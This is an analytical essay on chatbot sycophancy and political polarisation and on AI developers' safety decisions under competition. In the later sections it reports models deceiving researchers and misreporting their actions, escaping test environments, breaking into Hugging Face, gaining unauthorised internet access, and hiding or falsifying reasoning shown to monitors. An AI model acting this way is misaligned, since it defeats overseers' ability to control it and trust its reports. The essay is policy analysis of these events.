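The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), using tens of thousands of responses to questions about policy and society. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reports that the data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

James Rosen-Birch, a technologist who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), describes how it worked. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users and gave half of them beliefs taken from the survey. Each simulated user discussed political subjects with the leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated the user's opinion after the conversation as

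0.8 × the user's original position + 0.2 × the chatbot's position.

On average, Grok moved people towards the centre-right. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left, by similar amounts. All of them drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Burn-Murdoch had found that belief in such theories was more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

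The formula makes some convergence almost automatic. Suppose positions run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, and a chatbot always answers at −2. A user at −10 moves to −8.4 and one at 10 moves to 7.6, so the distance between them falls from 20 to 16. Any chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would reduce the distance by a fifth. Even a chatbot that answered at −9 for the first user and 9 for the second would reduce it slightly, to 19.6. Under this formula, a chatbot can push two people apart only if its answers to them are further apart than their positions.

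The analysis therefore provides evidence that chatbots are less extreme than hardliners, but the size of the effect depends on the 20% weight. Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch justified this weight with a study in *Science* in which chatbots were instructed to persuade people. This criticism is fair, since most chatbots have no such instructions. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a language model playing a user changes its mind the way a person does.

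His accusation that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy is weaker. Burn-Murdoch writes that his results held after he accounted for sycophancy and for the different chatbots that partisans use. Hardliners still moved towards the centre when the chatbot knew their politics. However, a conversation with a simulated user can't show what happens after months of use. Vox describes a man who had talked with ChatGPT for months before it began to affirm his paranoid delusions.

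*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects to the scale used to measure opinions. After discussing the data with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the questions exaggerated the differences between the parties, so that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the "hardliners" were ordinary Democrats. The scale also measures opinions about policy, not affective polarisation.

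### The reply from Brady and Finkel

The psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel replied in June 2026 with *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They accept that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but researchers had designed the chatbots in those experiments to challenge people with evidence. A company that sells advertising needs people to come back, so Brady and Finkel expect it to build a chatbot that agrees with its users. Those users would enjoy having their grievances confirmed and become more convinced that their opponents are stupid or wicked. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, just as nobody at Facebook set out to polarise America.

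Brady and Finkel describe the experiments correctly, but they cite no trial of a chatbot designed to maximise engagement. Their forecast relies mainly on the history of social media. Experiments there found that ranked feeds showed people more hostile posts but had only small effects on how they felt about the other party. The forecast also depends on advertising, which still brings in only a small part of OpenAI's revenue.

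Some evidence for their forecast comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, which Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. They preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. Short conversations with these chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while conversations with the chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect.

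These experiments make it plausible that a company could attract users by hardening their opinions. But the researchers told the chatbots how to behave, so the results do not show how readily commercial products agree with users about politics.

### Experiments with chatbots built to persuade

In the best-known experiment on conspiracy theories, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

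Later trials found similar results. Across nine trials, belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). That is enough to move someone from the median level of belief to about the 33rd percentile.

A chatbot can also argue for a politician. Researchers publishing in *Nature* had chatbots support candidates during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the conversations moved people by about 10 points, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The chatbots strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate, but they seemed to have more effect on opponents, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

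The *Science* study that Burn-Murdoch used was much larger, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and more than 700 political topics. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more convincing, and some instructions made it 27% more so, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*. Models that packed their arguments with factual claims were more persuasive. AEI reports that this worked whether or not the claims were true, so chatbots that can correct false beliefs can also create them.

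A few experiments have looked at feelings towards political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) found that animosity fell when people talked to a chatbot that played a supporter of the other party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), polarisation fell when Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot posing as a partisan who defied expectations, such as an opponent who agreed with them. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also found that polarisation fell in trials with representative American samples. All of these chatbots were specially designed, so Brady and Finkel's objection applies to them too. A company could offer a similar chatbot, but it would need a reason to.

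### How far commercial chatbots adapt to a user's politics

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested whether AI systems change their political answers to suit the user. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. In the conversations about abortion, a simulated user revealed a liberal, conservative or undecided view through small talk. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

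| Model | Replies that took no position | Replies that took a position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate, and nearly all to strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | About 4 for strong liberals and 0 for strong conservatives |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Liberal for most users, but 0.1 for strong conservatives |
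| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Liberal for everyone |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% | None |

GPT's answers give some support to both sides of the dispute. They moved more than three points towards the user's side, as Brady and Finkel would expect. But strong conservatives still got a compromise rather than agreement, as Burn-Murdoch would expect. Strong liberals mostly got their own view repeated. DeepSeek gives clearer support to the pessimists because its answers to strong conservatives matched their beliefs almost exactly, although it rarely answered.

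DeepSeek and Mistral refused to take a position on abortion when asked at the end of the conversation, but their earlier replies had leaned further towards the simulated user's view with each message. A test that asked only the final question would have missed this shift.

The models adapted much less when the facts or the moral judgement were clear. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held firm whatever the user believed. All six went along with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so they were able to please users even though they showed restraint about politics. Timoneda tested the models without the memory and extra instructions that consumer apps add, so the real products could be more or less agreeable.

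In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to a user's political opinions and to a user's political identity. They gave 13 models news items about 450 policy questions, sometimes with a political opinion and sometimes with only a label for the kind of voter the user was. Some models responded more to the opinion and others more to the label. A model that responds to the label has to infer the user's opinions from it, so a conservative who wants more welfare spending could get answers written for one who doesn't. An app that remembers its users' backgrounds might adapt its political answers to them without being asked.

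### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in most persuasion experiments are paid to talk about politics, which they may rarely do with a chatbot at home. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

In the first group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

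| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Margin of error | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and the hidden arguments to the 51st. The one-percentage-point change in support for a monthly payment could easily be due to chance.

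The chatbot had few chances to persuade people about basic income. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the first group to hear about it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested economic questions to ask, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

The arguments also changed the views of the people they reached by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A typical conversation with a hidden argument contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some effects may also have faded before the final survey.

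Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. At those rates, someone who has 20 conversations a week would discuss a political or social issue about once a week and an election about once every ten weeks. This supports the prediction in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that most people will continue to read little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.

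Hidden persuasion could also cost a company users. People in the first group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it noticeably less during the study. Williams could take this as evidence that the market punishes bias, but the chatbot always argued against the user's view. Users might not mind a chatbot that quietly took their side, which is the kind Brady and Finkel fear.

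Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people more or less polarised. The experiment also concerned a policy that has had supporters in both parties. Velez and colleagues expect a chatbot to have even less influence on more divisive issues.

### Politically branded chatbots

Chatbots could also divide the public if conservatives and liberals used different ones. Suppose Grok answers at 3 on the scale from −10 to 10, and a left-leaning rival answers at −3. If a voter at 1 uses Grok and a voter at −1 uses the rival, they would move to 1.4 and −1.4 under Burn-Murdoch's formula, widening the distance between them from 2 to 2.8. Hardliners at 8 and −8 would move closer together, to 7 and −7. A market split by party could therefore moderate the extremes while moving the much larger number of people near the middle further apart.

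Partisans already differ somewhat in the chatbots they consult. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites research on about 1.6 million requests on X in 2025 for Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot, to check a claim. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. But Vox reports that the two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a few, so people on X who chose different chatbots still got mostly the same facts. Grok also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Its verdicts on 188 posts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers matched each other (59.3%).

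Grok has since become more distinctive on some subjects. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Grok 4.3 also leaned towards conservative users on gun control when they had revealed only their view on abortion. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which studied six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election, found that Grok stood out on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

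xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model and presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half the Democrats. The more conservative a politician's votes in Congress were, the more conservative the author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as strong on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The comparison doesn't show which encyclopedia is more accurate, but someone who consults only one of them will get a different impression of the same politicians.

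Whether other companies follow may depend on where their money comes from. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers, rival papers adopt different political slants to avoid a price war, and AI companies with similar products could have the same motive. A company that sells mostly to businesses has more to lose, because a political brand could put off half its customers. Political branding can also go badly wrong. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and two months later it called itself "MechaHitler" after a faulty update.

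A chatbot identified with one political side would probably have less influence on the other. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that a chatbot was less able to correct people's misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. If conservatives came to see ChatGPT as a liberal product, it would lose some of its ability to correct their false beliefs, even if its answers stayed the same.

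### The opposite danger

If chatbots do bring people together, it may be around a mistaken view. Matthews acknowledges that network television produced a limited and slanted consensus. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the writer Walter Lippmann wanted experts to run for the public. He also concedes that they might make people's thinking less diverse, according to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*.

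From Arse to Elbow argues that because chatbots express conventional wisdom, they will repeat the experts' errors and push aside fringe opinions that later turn out to be right. Vox adds that honest mistakes could become harder to notice, and that in the worst case an authoritarian government could make the main chatbots support its version of events.

Chatbots already give quite similar answers to some political questions. In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took broadly similar positions, although their developers are in the United States, China and France. The chatbots' answers tended to be closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but Grok's were just as close to the right-wing Moderates. GPT differed mainly in being more neutral. The chatbots also generally followed instructions to argue for or against a proposal, so a user who asked for another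 view could get one.

Chatbots can also make people's writing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had used ideas from an AI model, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Competition may do little to prevent this. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models from different companies often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. This makes the result of Collina and colleagues less reassuring, because it depends on AI systems having different biases.

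Demand for branded chatbots could also grow if every leading chatbot seems to take the same side. People on the other side would want an alternative, and a company could make money by supplying it. Fox News found such an audience when cable television made room for more channels.

### Observations that would favour each forecast

| Forecast | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots bring people together | After several months, partisans given a chatbot agree more about facts and dislike each other less than partisans without one |
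| Flattery deepens division | Chatbots' political answers move closer to each user's views from one release to the next, and heavy users' opinions harden |
| Branded chatbots split the public | Conservatives and liberals move to different chatbots, and those chatbots increasingly disagree about facts |
| Chatbots make opinion uniform | People's views and wording become more alike, even on questions where the experts turn out to be wrong |
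| Chatbots change little | Political conversations stay rare, and trials lasting months find almost no difference between users and non-users |

An experiment could test the first two forecasts directly by giving some people a chatbot for several months, asking others to go without one, and measuring how both groups feel about the opposing party. Keeping the second group off chatbots would be hard now that more than a billion people use them, though researchers have paid people to give up Facebook for a study.

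That experiment would not show whether competition was responsible. To test that, researchers could repeat Timoneda's scripted conversations with every new release and compare the results with how many users each company was gaining or losing. If competition for consumers encourages political flattery, companies that have just lost users to a rival should release chatbots that agree more with their users' politics. The change should also be larger in the consumer apps than in the versions sold to businesses.

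## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Companies' decisions about testing and release dates are direct evidence on the safety claim because they show what developers do when caution has a downside for them. These decisions are hard to interpret because companies choose which ones to publicise and explain them in ways that suit the company. Readers therefore have to weigh a company's stated reason against what it would probably have done without rivals.

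### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. The newspaper attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which was released in April 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

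A few days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a technical explanation for faster testing. The company said advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still examine some models in depth.

Both accounts can be true. A test that runs overnight can replace some manual work, and an upgrade to a familiar model may need less scrutiny than GPT-4 did. But automated tests mostly check for dangers people have already thought of, and two months of probing can reveal others. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, ten days after publishing the framework.

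A monopolist would probably have automated its tests too, to save money, but it would have had less reason to refuse outside testers another month. The reports therefore support the safety claim, but they rely on anonymous sources and don't link the shorter tests to any particular rival's launch.

### A clause about rivals' safeguards

The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

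A reasonable argument for this is that a refusal by ChatGPT protects few people once a rival's model will help anyone write malware. But it becomes a problem when several developers reason the same way. Suppose three of them have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a fourth releases a model whose safeguards score 50. Each of the three could drop to 55 and still be more protective than the fourth. OpenAI's promise about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept the promise.

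The clause would have no purpose if OpenAI had no rivals, so it is direct evidence that the company expected competition to affect its safeguards. It does not show that OpenAI has weakened any of them.

In 2025 OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, a change with no obvious link to competition. It chose to handle persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary. The framework now gives priority to risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". Harm that builds up over years and can be undone doesn't meet that criterion, so the framework leaves out much of what critics fear about flattery and division.

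### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic named competition as a reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective-action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement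 quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. One company may also be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects such security to require help from national security agencies.

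A promise to stop until the safeguards are ready matters most when those safeguards are out of reach. A company without rivals would have had the same trouble with tests and security, but it could have kept the promise without being overtaken, although its investors would have lost money while they waited. Competition is therefore a plausible main cause of the change. Anthropic's own documents support that reading, though the company might also find it easier to blame rivals than to admit that it wanted the revenue.

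The February policy replaced the promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
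| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although a delay might be most valuable then.

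The first row closely matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic has written that behaviour into its policy, stating in advance that a rival's progress would shorten its delay. That makes the policy some of the best evidence for the safety claim, but it shows only what Anthropic plans to do, and the company may be more or less careful when the time comes.

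Dropping the promise also made later promises harder to believe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and some now consider any such commitment worthless. A promise of caution slows a rival only if the rival believes it, so the loss of trust matters even if Anthropic remains careful. Anthropic revised the policy three more times in the next three months.

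Anthropic says its old policy led it to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that the stronger safeguards it introduced in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies adopted similar filters. This fits the idea that a "race to the top" works best for affordable precautions, since Anthropic kept these safeguards but gave up the promise that might have forced it to fall behind.

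### Releases in autumn 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed by GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 18 November, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

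Frequent releases are weak evidence of hurried testing. A company that releases a model every six weeks could test each one for six months by testing four or five at a time. Several models may also share most of their training, and AI tools now do much of the work of building them. A monopolist that could improve its product this easily would probably release more often too, though perhaps not four times in seven weeks.

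In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed work on the model in early August because of this danger, and released it less than two months later with stronger safeguards. That is quick for a model with such abilities, but the dates don't show whether OpenAI would have found anything else if it had taken longer.

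### Models held back

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally, because it judged the model much better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

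Anthropic showed real restraint, because it could have sold general access two months earlier. But a company seven months ahead can wait two months without falling behind, so its lead may have made the decision easier. Giving selected organisations access first also brought Anthropic useful publicity and experience. Anthropic might have waited less if a rival had been about to release an equally good model, and its policy for highly capable models now allows for that.

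OpenAI's restraint in August 2026 is harder to attribute to a comfortable lead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI had found that Astra might have reached the Critical level, at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development for safety.

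The pause suggests that a written commitment can still constrain a company under intense competition. But OpenAI had another reason to act. In July, one of its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the break-in, but it was under so much scrutiny that it had more to lose from a second one.

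Anthropic didn't match OpenAI's pause. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even if that is true, OpenAI alone bore the disadvantages of pausing. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by then, because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels. Anthropic had revised its policy before reaching its own higher levels. New rules could be stricter or looser, but a company isn't tightly bound by a rule it can rewrite just as following it becomes burdensome.

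OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Gangwar adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

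Safety and sales may both have favored the cancellation. Businesses don't want to give their files to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so competition for business customers could have encouraged it, as defenders of markets would expect. Cancelling also had a limited downside, because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. A monopolist might have cancelled the model too. It would have had less to lose by cancelling, but fewer of its customers could have left over a bad model.

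OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the incident in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also says there that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to go ahead. It later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

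OpenAI published that account on 18 November, the same day EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments. The pauses came before the lawsuit, but OpenAI may already have feared one. Courts, customers and its engineers' own standards could each have led OpenAI to pause, and its documents don't show how much each contributed.

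### Employees' fears

Delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the race, because a company can keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some employees think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

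Part of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in capability but can also teach a model to cheat or get round safeguards if doing so earns a higher score. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. A developer that relied less on such training might end up selling a model that was easier to control but less capable.

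Researchers and employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

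These accounts deserve some weight because the people closest to the models know things that outsiders don't. But the sources are anonymous, "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces, and the accounts describe fears about what executives will do rather than what they have done. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's example of a training delay is more relevant than another late release would be, because it slows development itself, but the company didn't say how long the delay lasted.

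Employees can also restrain a company by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because of his safety concerns. He told Mills for an earlier article that he had since given talks to current employees, and described a continuous process of "conflicted feelings" inside the companies. AI companies compete for the same scarce researchers, which could reward caution even where competition for customers doesn't. But that competition could equally draw ambitious researchers to whichever company is moving fastest.

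### Whether investors are in a hurry

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). Investors paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed just above $97, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

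Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower development in September and did so again when the company went public. People who bought the shares could therefore have known his view. They may have been willing to wait longer for returns, or doubted that he would slow down.

Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so its investors were counting on distant profits. But long-term investors can still object to a delay. In a hypothetical example, if they see a 60% chance that Anthropic will dominate its market and be worth $2.5 trillion, and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing, they would value it at $1.5 trillion. A delay that lost the company an entire quarter's revenue, $16.8 billion, would reduce that value by about 1%. If the delay also let a rival move ahead and cut the chance of dominating to 50%, the value would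 fall by $250 billion, or a sixth.

Patient investors would therefore care much more about losing the lead than about losing sales. More patience wouldn't remove the pressure to race if they expected the winner to take most of the market. If they expected several companies to share it, they would lose little from a short delay.

Share prices give some evidence that investors dislike delay. Martin noted in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei, Sam Altman and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Falls later in the autumn also had other causes. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the future of data centre construction. Such worries might lead a company to release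 products sooner, or to slow down by spending less on the next model.

Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, according to Mills. Frontier developers would have to earn back their share of that spending even without rivals, but rivals could take the customers they need to do so.

OpenAI has delayed its own listing, which Altman attributed in September to safety concerns. Yicai reported in November that the company would be ready to list in 2027. While it stays private, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly results, which may make it easier to hold back a model. The delay also avoids selling shares in a falling market, though Altman announced it before the worst of the autumn's losses. Delaying the listing doesn't delay any product, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about two weeks after Altman's statement.

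### Who controls Anthropic

In the survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, most financial executives admitted they would cut long-term spending to meet an earnings target. Anthropic's founders have set up a dual-class share structure, which Fortune described in October 2026, so that public shareholders can't easily force them to make such cuts.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that shareholders decide. The seven co-founders hold that share together through a separate company.

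Suppose an investment fund buys a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares and wants the company to release a model that its safety staff would rather withhold. The fund can't replace most of the directors, because the trust chooses them. If the fund puts a proposal to a shareholder vote, the founders can defeat it even if every other shareholder votes in favor.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any votes. A founder who owns less of the company gains less from a higher share price, which may make a costly delay easier to accept. But the arrangement also lets the founders keep their power while bearing less of any financial loss, and shareholders could do little if the founders became reckless. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date,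 although amendments could change it.

Customers can still leave, so a long delay would hurt Anthropic no matter who held the votes. Shareholders can sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. The founders also want to stay at the frontier, partly because they think a leading company can influence its rivals.

This protection from impatient shareholders couldn't have prevented the February policy change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before it had any public shareholders, and it explained the decision by pointing to its competitors. The trust already existed at the time, and under the policy the board must approve changes after consulting it.

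### Records that would settle more

These cases show that rivals influence what companies write in their safety rules, and that companies sometimes stop work despite the cost. They can't show how often competition shortens a test. Companies announce a cancelled model or a pause, partly because it makes them look responsible, but when they cut a test by two weeks, that usually stays secret unless somebody leaks it. Outsiders also don't know how many launches companies have quietly delayed by a month for safety reasons.

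A better study would use the companies' internal records.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Planned and actual test dates for every model, alongside rivals' launch dates | Whether tests get shorter when a rival is about to launch |
| Advice from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its leaders' decisions | How often leaders overrule safety staff, and whether they mention competitors |
| Reports by Anthropic's staff that the company has broken its own policy | Whether it follows the policy when doing so is expensive |
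| Forecasts of the sales that a delay would cost | Whether a company held back only when it was cheap |

Some of these records should already exist. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic promises to give its board quarterly updates on reported breaches. It also promises to hire outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safe.

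OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers document why a reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. If companies kept dated versions of these documents, researchers could see whether the standard of evidence fell as a rival's launch approached.

Dates alone wouldn't show whether competition shortened a company's testing. A rival's launch might coincide with a shorter test because both companies had just gained access to the same new chips. Researchers would need to compare many releases from several companies, matching models of similar size and danger. Minutes of the meetings where executives chose a launch date would help separate these causes. California's lawsuit could bring some of OpenAI's documents into court, but because the case is about escaped agents, it will probably reveal more about how the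 company contains its models than about how it chooses when to release them.

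## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

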